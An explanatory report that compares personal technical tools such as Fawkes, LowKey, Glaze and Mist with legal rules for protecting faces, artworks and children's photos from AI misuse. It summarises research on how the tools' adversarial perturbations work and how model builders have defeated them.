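# Personal Technical Defences Against AI Misuse Compared With Legal Protection

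## The harms, the tools and the legal instruments

Anyone who posts photographs, drawings, recordings or writing online also supplies material for AI systems. Some of these systems can identify a stranger from a snapshot, copy an illustrator's style, or turn a school portrait into a fake nude. People who object can protect themselves in two broad ways. Personal technical defences are software that people apply to their own files or websites, such as a filter that disrupts a model's processing of a picture but barely changes how it looks to a person. Legal protection places obligations on others, such as requiring a company to get permission, a platform to take down an image, or whoever caused the damage to pay for it.

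The *user* is the person trying to protect their own face, voice or work. A *model builder* is anyone, from a large company to a teenager with an app, who collects the user's data to train, adapt or run a model without the user's consent. Security researchers sometimes reverse the roles of attacker and defender. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) calls the user "the attacker" because the user interferes with a model, though it admits that the model's trainer is the one invading somebody's privacy.

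### Three cases

In 2022 Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, learned from friends and fans that a stranger on Reddit had made an AI model that imitated her style. Baio (2022) interviewed them both for *Invasive Diffusion*. The stranger, an engineering student in Canada, had used 32 of Mengert's illustrations to adapt Stable Diffusion, a free image generator. This took about two and a half hours on a rented processor and cost less than $2. He released the model for anyone to use, and people called up the style by typing Mengert's name. Mengert said she would have refused if he had asked. She could not have given permission for some of the pictures anyway, because clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House owned them. That complicates any law built on copyright, because the person whose style a picture carries may not be the person who owns it.

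Mengert did not think the imitations were good, but her name on the tool bothered her most. After Baio passed this on, the student renamed the model and added a note that Mengert had no connection with it. The same problem occurs in commercial products. May (2026), in *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well*, reported that ChatGPT had been signing imitation New Yorker cartoons with the names of real cartoonists.

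For most working artists, the larger worry is income. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Glaze* that independent artists live mainly on commissions and find clients by posting samples. A model that copies an artist's style competes for the same clients, and its output can crowd the originals out of search results. In their survey of about 1,200 people, nearly all of them artists, 97% expected imitation to reduce some artists' job security. Of those who posted their work online, 53% expected to post less or had already cut back. These figures don't measure actual losses, and the researchers recruited respondents through professional networks that were already campaigning on the issue.

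Face search can identify almost anyone, including people who have never posted a picture of themselves. Suppose a woman appears in a photo on her running club's public website. A company copies the photo, computes a numerical description of her face and stores it with the page's address. Years later, a man photographs her on a train and uploads the picture to a search service, which returns the club's page, and with it her town and perhaps her name. PimEyes, on its page *Face Search And Reverse Image Search Engine*, offers such searches to everyone, promises results in under five seconds, and presents the service as a way for people to monitor their own images. Clearview AI, whose customers include police departments, had scraped more than 3 billion images by 2020. The title of Vlačihová's article on the two companies, *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"), gives a newer figure. Lacsina,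 in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, reports that Clearview is testing a tool that follows a match by looking for the person's possible addresses, employers, associates and social media accounts.

The student's case comes from a Pennsylvania lawsuit in which more than a dozen girls and their parents sued Lancaster Country Day School and several unnamed AI companies, as reported in Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*. In the amended complaint, described in Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026), the families allege that two male students made about 350 sexually explicit images of at least 59 girls from school photos, yearbooks, Instagram, TikTok and FaceTime chats, and that the images spread through services including Discord. They say the school received an anonymous tip in November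 2023 but failed to report it or investigate properly, and that the image-making continued until at least May 2024. The complaint also states that both boys pleaded guilty to felony charges in March 2026, which Bot Mutiny had not confirmed. The filing contains no reply from the school and no findings by a court.

UNICEF (2026) uses the word "nudification" for AI tools that strip or alter the clothing in a photo. In a study of 11 countries that it ran with ECPAT and INTERPOL, at least 1.2 million children said that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes within the past year. In Focal News' *Union County Mothers Speak Out After AI-Generated Nude Images of Their Daughters* (2026), two mothers in North Carolina describe how classmates made nude images of girls aged 13 and 14 from a single softball photo.

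These cases involve different technical processes. The student in Canada changed a model, while the face-search company only added an entry to a database. If the allegations are right, the boys in Pennsylvania did not need to train anything, because they could run a photo through a finished product. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) treats this direct editing as a greater risk than custom imitation because it takes minimal coding knowledge and little computing power. A tool that disrupts one of these processes may not affect the others.

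### From a posted file to a model

Scraping is automated copying from websites. A program called a crawler loads a page, saves its images and text, follows the links to other pages, and repeats. For image generators, scrapers collect pictures together with their alt text, the short descriptions that web authors attach to images. LAION, a public dataset of such pairs, contains 5 billion images from 3 billion web pages. Shan and colleagues note that collectors typically discard only the pairs whose text is very short or does not fit the picture, so copyrighted and private images stay in. Crawlers also put a load on the sites they visit. Nanda (2026), in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats*, reported that scrapers targeted Cara, the photographer Zhang Jingna's social platform for artists, three times in August 2026, which caused Zhang stress and cost her money.

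A text-to-image generator is trained on a huge number of captioned pictures. One component, the feature extractor, reduces each picture to a list of numbers describing its content and look, and training adjusts another component until it can predict those numbers from the caption alone. When somebody later types a prompt, the system predicts the numbers and a decoder turns them into a picture. A general model of this kind can imitate an artist by name only if its training data included a lot of that artist's labelled work, so being obscure used to offer some protection. Fine-tuning took most of that protection away. It continues the training of a finished model on a small set of pictures and ties whatever is distinctive in them to a word or name. According to Shan and colleagues, about 20 artworks are enough, and the process takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Baio did it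 with 30 photos of himself for about 40 cents, after the unmodified generator had failed to produce his face.

David Gifford and Zheng Dai found that diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion, can reproduce an artist's style even when the training data excluded that artist's work, according to MIT News' *Does generative AI actually copy artists?*. Altering the artist's files can't prevent this kind of imitation, and neither can a law that applies only when those files were in the dataset.

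Face search also depends on a feature extractor, which here turns a cropped face into an *embedding*, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. The extractor is trained to place photos of the same person close together and photos of different people far apart. To identify a new photo q, the system computes its embedding f(q) and finds the stored photo r with the smallest distance ‖f(q) − f(r)‖. If embeddings had just two numbers, a new photo at (0.2, 0.9) would be about 0.14 away from a stored photo at (0.3, 0.8) and about 1.06 away from one at (0.9, 0.1). The system would return the nearer one, provided 0.14 was below its threshold for a match. Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, point out that a good extractor needs millions of labelled faces to train, so many operators buy or license one. A single stored photo can be enough to make the woman from the running club findable, even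 if her face was not among those used for training.

Most of the tools that alter files exploit a weakness that researchers first described in 2013: a change too faint for people to see can flip a neural network's output. Write the original image as x, a long list of brightness values. The user publishes

x' = x + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i.

The list δ is the *perturbation* and ε is the most that any one value may change. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, ε = 8 lets a value of 120 become anything from 112 to 128. These small changes can have a large combined effect because a one-megapixel colour photo has three million such values. The software calculates how the model's output would respond to a small shift in each value, then chooses the direction of each shift so that the effects add up. A larger ε allows more disturbance to the model but damages the picture more visibly. Audio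 works the same way, with sound samples in place of pixels. *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of these methods by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), adds the condition that the model must still fail after any changes made to the file before it reaches the model. A platform may compress or resize the file, or a model builder may apply *purification*, which is processing meant to disable the perturbation while preserving the content.

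To calculate δ, the software needs a model, and the user rarely has the right one because face-search companies do not release their extractors. The tool therefore uses a stand-in, or surrogate, usually a public model, and relies on the perturbation to *transfer* to the real target. It often does, because separately trained models learn to depend on many of the same faint patterns that human eyes ignore. But a model with a different design or different training data may depend on other patterns, and then the perturbation has little effect. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues stress that the user usually cannot check whether the perturbation has transferred, because the target model is out of reach. The model builder also has a *second-mover advantage*, because the perturbation is fixed once somebody has copied the published file, while the builder can still choose another model or method months or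 years later.

### Kinds of tool and kinds of law

*Cloaking* adds a perturbation to a file so that a model fails to recognise, imitate or edit what the file shows. Fawkes does this for faces and Glaze for artworks. *Poisoning* means publishing altered data so that a model trained on it learns something false or works worse for everyone. Researchers use these terms more loosely. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call Fawkes a poisoning tool because the altered photos corrupt what a system learns about a face. Fawkes counts as cloaking in this report because its purpose is to hide one person.

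*Opt-out signals and blocking* do not change the file itself. An opt-out signal is a machine-readable statement that content may not be used for AI, such as a line in robots.txt (a text file listing the parts of a website that crawlers should not visit) or the NoAI tags on Cara. It works if the crawler's operator chooses to respect it or the law requires them to. Blocking means refusing to serve any visitor that appears to be a crawler. Many site owners make neither decision and keep the *vendor default*, the setting that their platform or hosting company applies unless they change it.

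A *consent rule* is a legal rule that allows a use only with permission (opt-in) or only if the person has not objected (opt-out). Mengert had said nothing about AI training before the student took her pictures. Her silence would count as a refusal under an opt-in rule and as permission under an opt-out rule. The European Union's AI Act contains an opt-out rule. Zhang and colleagues note that the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to honour machine-readable copyright reservations, which gives some opt-out signals legal force.

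A *platform duty* obliges a service to prevent, remove or report misuse, whether or not the service caused it. In a case like the one in Pennsylvania, the messaging service where the images circulate could have such a duty. A *liability rule* makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, and the Pennsylvania families are relying on one. Their complaint lists the AI firms as "John Doe AI Companies 1-10" because the families do not yet know who ran the image generators. Criminal law also applies after the harm, but a conviction punishes the offender and does not by itself compensate the girls.

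Zhang and colleagues describe litigation and regulation as responses to misuse that has already happened, and tools as measures an owner can take beforehand. This description fits lawsuits, but it fits consent rules less well because they are supposed to prevent copying. The table shows where each kind of protection could, in principle, interrupt the path from publication to harm.

| Stage | Illustrator | Person in a face index | Student |
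|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Cloak or poison the portfolio | Cloak the photos she controls | Cloak the photo |
| Copying | Opt-out signal, blocking, consent rule for training data | Blocking by the host site, consent rule for face data | Very little, since a classmate can save a photo by hand |
| Training, indexing or editing | Cloak or poison spoils the fine-tuning | Cloak misplaces the embedding; consent rule forces deletion | Cloak spoils the edit; duty on the toolmaker to refuse it |
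| Output and spread | Duty on the site that hosts the model | Duty on the search service to remove results | Duty on platforms to remove and report |
| Harm | Liability of the imitator or AI company | Liability of the search company | Liability of the makers, the toolmaker or the school |

### Five questions

Perturbations and statutes are hard to compare, but the same five questions apply to both. One is who must act. A cloak requires the user to treat every picture before posting it, while an opt-in rule requires the model builder to ask permission. Another is who is covered. Software protects only the files people have run through it, which leaves out the running club's photo and everything posted in earlier years. A law protects the people and kinds of material it names, which may not include an artist's style, and the student who copied Mengert's work was counting on that omission.

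The comparison should also cover how long the protection lasts, since a published file cannot adapt and a deleted image can reappear on another site. It should include the burdens of protection and who bears them. Users spend computing time and accept visible damage to their pictures, companies have to comply with the law, and whoever sues pays legal fees. Third parties can be affected too. Wenger and colleagues, who judge face-protection tools by similar criteria, warn that a tool that makes a system mistake the user for somebody else may cause trouble for that other person.

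Finally, the protections differ in who must enforce them. A working cloak needs no enforcer. An opt-out signal needs crawler operators who honour it or an authority willing to punish those who don't. A liability rule needs a plaintiff who can afford a lawsuit and find out whom to sue.

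## Cloaking faces against recognition

Researchers call the photos stored in a face-search system its *gallery*. People control some of these photos, because many come from their own social media accounts. They rarely control the new photo that the system has to identify, which may come from a stalker, a shop camera or the police. Fawkes and LowKey therefore alter the photos people post, so that the system links a person's name to features their real face does not have.

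### How Fawkes and LowKey alter a photo

Fawkes works in three steps, which Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, explain with a user called Alice. The program first takes some strangers from a public dataset of faces, runs their photos and Alice's through a feature extractor, and picks the stranger whose average embedding is most unlike hers. It then pairs each of Alice's pictures x with a picture t of that stranger and looks for the perturbation δ that solves

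minimise Dist(Φ(t), Φ(x + δ)), with |δ| < ρ.

Φ is the extractor and Dist is the distance between two embeddings. ρ limits a measure of how different the two versions look to a person. The finished picture still looks like Alice, but its embedding is close to the stranger's. Alice has to do the third step herself, by keeping unaltered pictures offline and removing her name from the photos her friends post.

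A system that collects the cloaked pictures stores Alice's name with the wrong features. When a camera later captures her real face, the closest faces in the gallery belong to other people, so the system identifies her as one of them. This works even if the stranger is not in the gallery, but the gallery must include a reasonable number of other people. In tests, Fawkes protected the user 68% of the time when the gallery contained two people and more than 99% of the time when it contained more than six.

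Fawkes gave perfect protection when the user and the model builder used the same extractor. It did worse with different extractors until the team calculated the cloaks with extractors trained to resist small perturbations, which raised protection above 95%. The team also tested three commercial services: Microsoft Azure Face, Amazon Rekognition and Face++, a Chinese system. They uploaded 50 cloaked photos of one co-author and asked each service to identify the same person in 32 unaltered ones. All three services failed every time when the cloaks were calculated with a resistant extractor. Ordinary cloaks protected the co-author from Amazon only 34% of the time and never protected them from Face++.

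Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, considered this test too easy. Real galleries are far larger than 50 pictures, and a police department may look through a list of candidates instead of taking the first match. Their own tool has no target stranger. It pushes the altered picture x' away from the original according to four extractors at once. In outline, it maximises

the average over extractors i of [dᵢ(x, x') + dᵢ(x, G(x'))], minus α · P(x, x').

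Here dᵢ is the distance between two embeddings under extractor i, and G blurs the picture, so the second distance rewards perturbations that survive smoothing. P measures visible change, and α sets its weight. Using four extractors makes the cloak more likely to work on a fifth that the user has never seen.

To test LowKey, the team cloaked the gallery photos of 100 out of 530 people. For the Amazon test, they added a million pictures of other people. The table shows how often each service identified the 100 people in new, unaltered photos.

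| Gallery photos | Amazon, first match | Amazon, top 50 matches | Microsoft, first match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Cloaked with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Cloaked with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Fawkes had scored 100% against the same two companies in its creators' tests, so a protection rate means little without the details of the test. LowKey's own figures also depend on the conditions. With full-size photos of ten people, Amazon still listed the right person among its top 50 matches for 32.5% of new photos, even at LowKey's strongest setting. The cloaks are visible, mostly as changed skin texture and spots. When the team made them fainter, Amazon's top-50 rate in the main test rose from 2.4% to 17.2%. Cherepanova and colleagues suspected that no invisible change could fool a good system and warned that a specially built system might get round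 LowKey.

### Why the user has to move first

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued that these tests left out most of the contest. They described it as a game, beginning with a static version:

1. The user cloaks a set of photos X to get X′ and publishes them, labelled with the user's identity.
2. The model builder trains a model f on X′ and the labels.
3. Somebody shows f an unaltered photo x of the user, whose correct label is y.
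4. The user wins if f(x) ≠ y and the cloaked photos still look like the originals.

The game ends there, but in reality people keep posting pictures and companies keep scraping them, so the researchers also defined a version with repeated rounds. In each round, the user publishes new pictures, cloaked with whatever tool is current. The builder adds them to everything collected earlier and may pick a new training method. Both players can change strategy, but only the builder can apply a new strategy to old pictures.

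Suppose Alice cloaks her photos with one tool in 2020 and switches to a better one in 2022. In 2023 the builder of a face recognition system gets a model that the 2020 cloaks do not fool. The builder can then match Alice against her older photos, even if the 2022 cloaks still fool the model. Adult faces change slowly enough for this to work. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite research in which a system trained on photos of a person at 20 could reliably recognise that person at 30.

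The second-mover advantage of a recognition system's builder also comes from better information. A cloaking tool for the general public has to be easy to get, so the builder can run it on any pictures and study the results, while the tool's user has no such access to the builder's model.

### What happened when the builder responded

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the cloaks on FaceScrub, which has more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They treated one celebrity at a time as the user, cloaked all of that person's photos in the gallery at the tools' strongest settings, and had the system identify the person in other, unaltered photos. They averaged the results over 20 celebrities. The cloaks worked fairly well against an ordinary model whose builder made no effort to adapt. The system misidentified cloaked users 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected users.

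The researchers then trained the model on cloaked and uncloaked photos of 265 other celebrities. Its error rate for cloaked users fell to the same level as for everyone else, which *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, an ICLR Blogposts commentary on the study, puts at 5–8%. The researchers also built a detector that caught 99.8% of cloaked photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked. A builder could use it to discard cloaked photos and keep any unaltered ones. The researchers add that the police might take an interest in people whose photos are cloaked.

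Some models resisted the cloaks without any such training. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, seriously disrupted only the model its makers had designed it against. The April 2021 version produced a 100% error rate in its target model and fooled several older ones. But it failed against MagFace, a face-recognition model released in March 2021, and against CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI that the researchers had adapted to faces. LowKey fooled MagFace but was much less effective against CLIP, which misidentified LowKey's users 16% of the time, about twice its normal error rate.

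Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that the builder of a face recognition system can wait for better models to defeat cloaks. The release dates only partly support this. The original Fawkes failed against models that appeared within a year. But the updated Fawkes failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier, and LowKey failed against CLIP, which appeared in the same month. A cloak may therefore fail against a model its designers left out, even if that model is not newer.

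A separate experiment with photos of everyday objects is better evidence of how protection holds up over time. Researchers altered the photos to fool four leading models from 2015, then tested later models on them. A model from December 2015 had the right label among its top five guesses for 36% of the photos, and one from October 2020 did for 86%.

Switching to a better cloak did not help users who had already posted pictures with a weak one. When half of a person's photos carried the original Fawkes cloak and half the updated one, the recognition model's error rate was 6%, compared with 100% when all of them carried the updated cloak. The system needs only one good match, which the weakly cloaked photos supplied.

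For the same reason, a single uncloaked photo among cloaked ones broke the protection. Shan and colleagues had already found that Fawkes's success rate fell below 39% when more than 15% of a user's pictures were uncloaked. They suggested opening a second account under another name and filling it with images whose embeddings are close to those of the user's real face. This kept protection above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of the pictures were uncloaked. But a builder can bypass the second account by using only photos posted before the first cloaking tools existed. The woman in the running-club photo may have had her picture online for years by then.

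The study's set-up was artificial. The photos were neatly sorted by person and only one person at a time used a cloak, which may have made the builder's job easier. Other choices favoured the cloaks, since the researchers counted only the system's first guess and did not apply the unknown cropping and resizing that a real service would.

### Can there be an arms race?

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that people who cloak their photos, unlike the sides in an arms race, can't recover from a setback, because a new cloak can't protect a picture that somebody has already copied.

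This is convincing for photos already in a gallery. The user's perturbation must defeat every model anyone builds for as long as the face stays recognisable, and it fails if even one model works. The researchers have not proved that such a lasting perturbation is impossible, but a user who had one could not know it.

The contest over new photos is closer to a race. Someone with no earlier pictures online could benefit from each improvement in cloaking for as long as it lasted. The researchers describe a "short arms-race" over systems that send doubtful matches to a second, more resistant model. Users could respond by coordinating their cloaks so that one person's cloaked pictures resembled another's real face and produced confident mistakes. The builder could then use a detector to find those pictures, and the users would lose again because they had chosen their cloaks first. The researchers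 also consider a cloak with a secret random element for each user, which might stop builders from learning from the public tool. They call its design an open problem, and it would not stop a builder who waits.

The argument assumes that the builder keeps old photos and processes them again. The extra computing probably won't prevent this. In one experiment the researchers paired an accurate model with a resistant one and sent fewer than 2% of ordinary photos through both, with no loss of accuracy. A legal duty to delete the old photos would be a greater obstacle, since the waiting strategy depends on them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation.

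ICLR Blogposts agrees about the long run but argues for technical tools as a stopgap, because laws take time and differ between countries. It notes that the paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept such a final verdict. A few months of protection could matter a lot to somebody hiding from a violent former partner. However, that person would have to trust a tool without being able to see whether it had failed, and might post pictures they would otherwise have kept private.

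### Face cloaks in 2025 and 2026

Newer cloaks are easier to use and fool more models, but they have not overturned this conclusion. *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler way for the builder to respond. The paper notes that earlier tests kept the gallery fixed, whereas a determined tracker would add every newly recognised photo of the target to the gallery and search again. In a trial on one person, this raised the share of photos the system identified from about 39% to 99% for Fawkes and from 9% to 99% for LowKey. The process usually takes four to eight rounds and very little computing time.

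More recent tools that hide the perturbation in realistic digital make-up failed in the same way. Fan and colleagues think this happens because cloaks made by the same tool resemble each other, so each photo the tracker recognises makes the rest easier to find. Their own tool, DivTrackee, makes each cloak different from the last. With DivTrackee, the updating tracker found only about 30% of the target's pictures across three photo collections. It found about 50% on high-resolution photos, and DivTrackee also did worse against Face++, the only commercial service tested.

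Finding three photos in ten may still be enough for a stalker, since one of them could show a workplace. A real tracker might also be more capable than the one tested, which updated its gallery but never retrained its feature extractor. Fan and colleagues say retraining might improve tracking and leave it to future work. They accept that the user is "perpetually at a disadvantage" after publication, but regard this as a hard research problem and deny that the disadvantage is "fundamental". DivTrackee partly supports their view by showing that better design can make cloaks last longer against one kind of response, but it offers no way to repair a cloak that a later model defeats.

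Other researchers have tried to make cloaking more convenient. In the LowKey team's tests on a graphics card, Fawkes took 54 seconds per picture and LowKey took 32. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) presents FaceCloak, which needs one photo of the user. It generates eight synthetic pictures of the same person with different expressions, poses and lighting, then calculates a single perturbation, or mask, that works on all of them. The user can then add this mask to any picture almost instantly. Across six recognition models, a cloaked photo failed to match the same person's other photos in 81–88% of cases on average, depending on the photo collection and the surrogate model. The masks also remained effective after common changes such as blurring and compression.

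However, those models date from about 2015 to 2021, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. Yahn and colleagues did not test FaceCloak against a recognition model trained on its masks. Putting the same mask on every picture also creates the kind of similarity that Fan and colleagues blame for earlier failures. Yahn and colleagues say that FaceCloak is not a "catch-all solution".

Some tools instead alter faces so that a recognition model trained on them does badly on unaltered ones. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) notes that existing protections, including these, lose much of their effect when somebody resizes or compresses the pictures or turns them grey. It tries to fix the resizing problem. Even a complete fix would not help the woman from the running club, because a search company can index her photo without training on it.

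### Make-up, glasses and clothing

People can also change how they look to the camera. Security researchers call this *evasion* because it alters the new photo that the system has to identify. They use *poisoning* for altering the pictures that the system learns from or stores. Evasion can work when a stranger takes the picture, a case in which Fawkes and LowKey give the user no control. With evasion, unlike poisoning, the camera's operator chooses a model first, and the person can then pick a disguise to suit it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore say that evasion favours the person.

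That advantage is hard to use in practice. Researchers have made printed glasses that cause a system to misidentify the wearer, stickers for hats, and bright patterns for sweatshirts that stop software from detecting a person. Shan and colleagues object that such accessories are conspicuous and that their designers need full access to the exact model behind the camera. An update to the model can make them useless. Lighting and the angle of the head also change how the pattern looks in the photo. Other designs require a 3D-printed mask, a projector that shines a pattern onto the face, or make-up calculated separately for each wearer.

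Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, looked for face-paint patterns that anyone could apply. They used a computer to adjust the width, angle and colours of stripes and chevrons so that recognition models made as many mistakes as possible. Results varied widely between models. In simulations, one chevron pattern with a restricted palette cut the accuracy of FaceNet, an older system, to about 4%, but left TransFace, which uses the newer transformer design, at 71% and another model at 83%. The researchers also painted three patterns on real faces, took 1,120 photos of 20 people, and found that the effect was weaker than in the simulations.

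A painted face also attracts attention from everyone nearby, and the wearer usually can't find out which recognition model the operator is using. A disguise that works on the day may still fail later, because an operator who saves the footage can run a newer model on it a year afterwards, when the wearer can no longer change the disguise.

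## Cloaking artworks against style imitation

Artists can also cloak their work. Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth perturb pictures before the artist posts them, so that a model trained on the copies produces a different style or garbled images. These tools are hard to test because people can disagree about whether a generated picture looks like the artist's work, whereas the name a face-search system returns is either right or wrong. Much of the dispute about the tools concerns the tests.

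### How an imitator trains on a style

The feature extractor in Stable Diffusion and similar generators is called the *encoder*, and its compressed description of a picture is called the *latent*. Another component, the *denoiser*, generates new pictures. During training, software adds random noise to a latent, the denoiser predicts that noise using the caption as a hint, and the software adjusts the denoiser to reduce its error. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt.

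An imitator continues this training on the artist's pictures. When Shan and colleagues did this to test Glaze, they had captioning software describe each picture ("mountain range") and added the artist's name to the caption, so that including the name in any prompt would produce the style. DreamBooth, a popular version of the technique, uses a made-up word instead of a name. It also mixes in generic pictures of the same kind of subject so that the model can still draw ordinary examples. Textual Inversion, a lighter method, searches for a new "word" (a list of numbers) that makes the existing model reproduce the style without changing the denoiser. All of these methods normally leave the encoder unchanged.

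### Disrupting the encoder or the denoiser

Glaze targets the encoder. It starts by having a generator redraw the artwork x in some other style T, with the same subject and layout. The redrawn version is Ω(x, T). Glaze then looks for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), with |δ| < p.

Φ is now the encoder, and p limits the visible change. Glaze alters the picture within that limit to bring its latent as close as possible to that of the redrawn version. The Glaze Project, the University of Chicago team behind the tool, gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that still looks like one to people but that a model encodes as something like a Jackson Pollock.

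The formula is almost the same as Fawkes's, but when Shan and colleagues tried Fawkes and LowKey on art, both protected it poorly, even with highly visible cloaks. An image generator's latent records objects, positions and colours as well as style, so a cloak that shifts all of these wastes the small change it is allowed to make to the image on features other than style. Glaze's target shows the same scene as the original, so its cloak mainly shifts the style.

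A perturbation can also target the denoiser by making the noise in the picture as hard as possible to predict. But fine-tuning reduces this prediction error, so an imitator's training may undo the protection. Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023) deal with this in *Anti-DreamBooth* by simulating the imitator's training. Their program fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean pictures and calculates a perturbation that raises the copy's error. It then fine-tunes the model on the perturbed pictures and repeats the cycle. They designed the tool to stop people from generating fake photos of a particular person, but it also disrupts the imitation of art.

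Mist can target the encoder, the denoiser or both. For the encoder, it pulls the latent of every picture towards that of one fixed image, a dense pattern made of the word "MIST". Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, tested the options on paintings by Van Gogh and used an automated measure of the share of generated images that resembled the originals. Against Textual Inversion, which doesn't change the denoiser, targeting the denoiser worked best and cut the share from 90% to 2%. Against DreamBooth, which does change it, targeting both worked best and brought the share down to 10%, compared with 26% for the encoder alone and 38% for the denoiser alone. However, when Liang and Wu cropped and resized the protected pictures before training, the 10% rose to 72%, not far below the 88% for unprotected ones.

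### Glaze's tests with artists

Shan and colleagues argued that only artists can judge whether an imitation has succeeded. They collected 26 to 34 unpublished pieces from each of four working artists, added works by historical painters, and trained imitation models on cloaked and uncloaked versions. Survey participants then saw four imitations beside four originals and rated how well the protection had worked. The first survey had 1,156 participants from the art community, and 151 of them also took a second, more detailed survey.

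| Situation | Share who rated the protection successful |
|---|---|
| No cloak | 4–5% |
| All pictures cloaked | 93–94% |
| Imitator uses a commercial imitation service | 92% |
| Imitator's encoder differs from the one Glaze used | over 90% |
| Only a quarter of the pictures cloaked | 87% |
| Imitator trains the model to resist cloaks | over 88% |
| Imitator adds noise or compresses the pictures, then repairs the output | over 85% |

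Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had defeated Fawkes and LowKey by training a model to resist cloaks. Shan and colleagues attribute the different result for art cloaks to the different kind of output. A face recognition system usually still picks the right name when a cloak is weakened, so the cloak has no effect. A weakened art cloak still shifts every generated picture slightly towards the wrong style, and an imitation has to be good to be useful. The artists also counted the protection as successful when the imitation was simply ugly.

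At the cloaking strength used in the tests, 92% of the artists were willing to post the cloaked version in place of the original. About a third would have posted pictures with clearly visible distortion, and some explained that losing their style would be far worse.

The result for partly cloaked portfolios matters most to established artists. Hollie Mengert could not have cloaked the illustrations that the student copied in 2022, because Glaze came out in March 2023. An artist in her position can only cloak new work and hope that it dilutes the old. Shan and colleagues' findings are somewhat encouraging. More than 40% of the artists with work online expected to add enough new work in a year that cloaking it would cover over a fifth of their portfolio, and most said their style had changed over their career.

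But the 87% figure assumes the imitator trains on the whole mixture. As with faces, an imitator could use only older pictures or try to filter out the cloaked ones. The detector Shan and colleagues tried found barely half of the cloaked pictures. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) later found in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* that Glaze's perturbations have a regular structure that makes them consistently detectable, which the removal tool LightShed exploits.

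### An independent test

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) compared all three tools under the same conditions in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*. They chose ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and 18 pictures by each. For every artist they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 once on clean pictures and once on cloaked ones, using a publicly available training script. In the cloaked case they assumed the imitator had no unprotected pictures, which favours the tools. The models then produced images for ten prompts, such as "a golden apple" and "a village in a thunderstorm".

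Five raters judged which image in each pair had the higher quality and, separately, which better matched the artist's style. The score is the percentage of votes for the image from the model trained on cloaked art. With ten prompts and five raters, there are 50 votes per artist on each question. A score near 0% means the protection works, while 50% means an imitator can copy protected art as well as unprotected art.

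The researchers trained on the cloaked pictures directly and after four kinds of purification. The best single method, based on AI upscaling, reached a median above 40% for each of the three tools. It needs only ready-made software and no access to the generator's internals. The average style scores were as follows:

| Tool | No purification | Upscaling-based purification | Best of four methods for each image |
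|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 22% | 44% | 52% |
| Glaze | 31% | 42% | 51% |
| Mist | 19% | 44% | 53% |

The last column is slightly biased towards the imitator, who gets four attempts at each image while the comparison model gets one, though a real imitator can also make many attempts.

The most awkward result for Glaze came from the test with no attempt at circumvention. Hönig and colleagues put its score at 30%, whereas they calculate that the original evaluation implied at most 10%. They attribute the gap mainly to small differences in the training script. The script they received from Glaze's developers used an older version of Stable Diffusion than the paper stated, and it made worse imitations even from clean pictures. An artist can't choose the imitator's script, so a cloak that depends on it gives uncertain protection. The question format also matters. Shan and colleagues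 had people judge the protection on its own, so a poor imitation counted in the cloak's favour even if clean pictures would have produced an equally poor one.

The study also has weaknesses. It covered only ten artists, and its raters were paid online workers because most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study exposing the tools' limits. Non-artists' opinions are still relevant, since some of them might buy an imitation. The researchers tested Mist only in its encoder mode because they could not get its denoiser mode to protect reliably. They tested Glaze 1.1.1 as a finished application because its developers would not share the code. The Glaze Project keeps the code closed to make circumvention harder, but this also makes the tool's effectiveness harder for outsiders to check.

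A score of 30% is still well below 50%, and the tools reduced image quality scores further, to averages of 9–22% when nobody purified the pictures. Cloaks hinder an imitator who makes no effort to get around them, which may deter some. They offer much less protection against one who spends a little time using ready-made software.

### The reply and the updates

The researchers told the developers about their results before publishing them. In its reply, the Glaze Project confirmed that the upscaling method significantly weakened version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. It objected that the method replaces many of the artist's pixels with ones generated by a model, so more thorough purification also destroys more of the style. In its tests, faces, textured art and high-contrast art degraded most, while smooth, flat styles such as cartoons were easier to purify without much loss. The project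 first tested its own version of the method, then later added results from the researchers' code and acknowledged that this produced better images.

The two groups also disagree about what follows from such a result. Hönig and colleagues warn that a tool with a false reputation for safety may lead artists to post work they would otherwise hold back. The Glaze Project compares its software to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though they sometimes fail and need constant updates. It adds that most artists know this and are prepared to cloak their pictures again.

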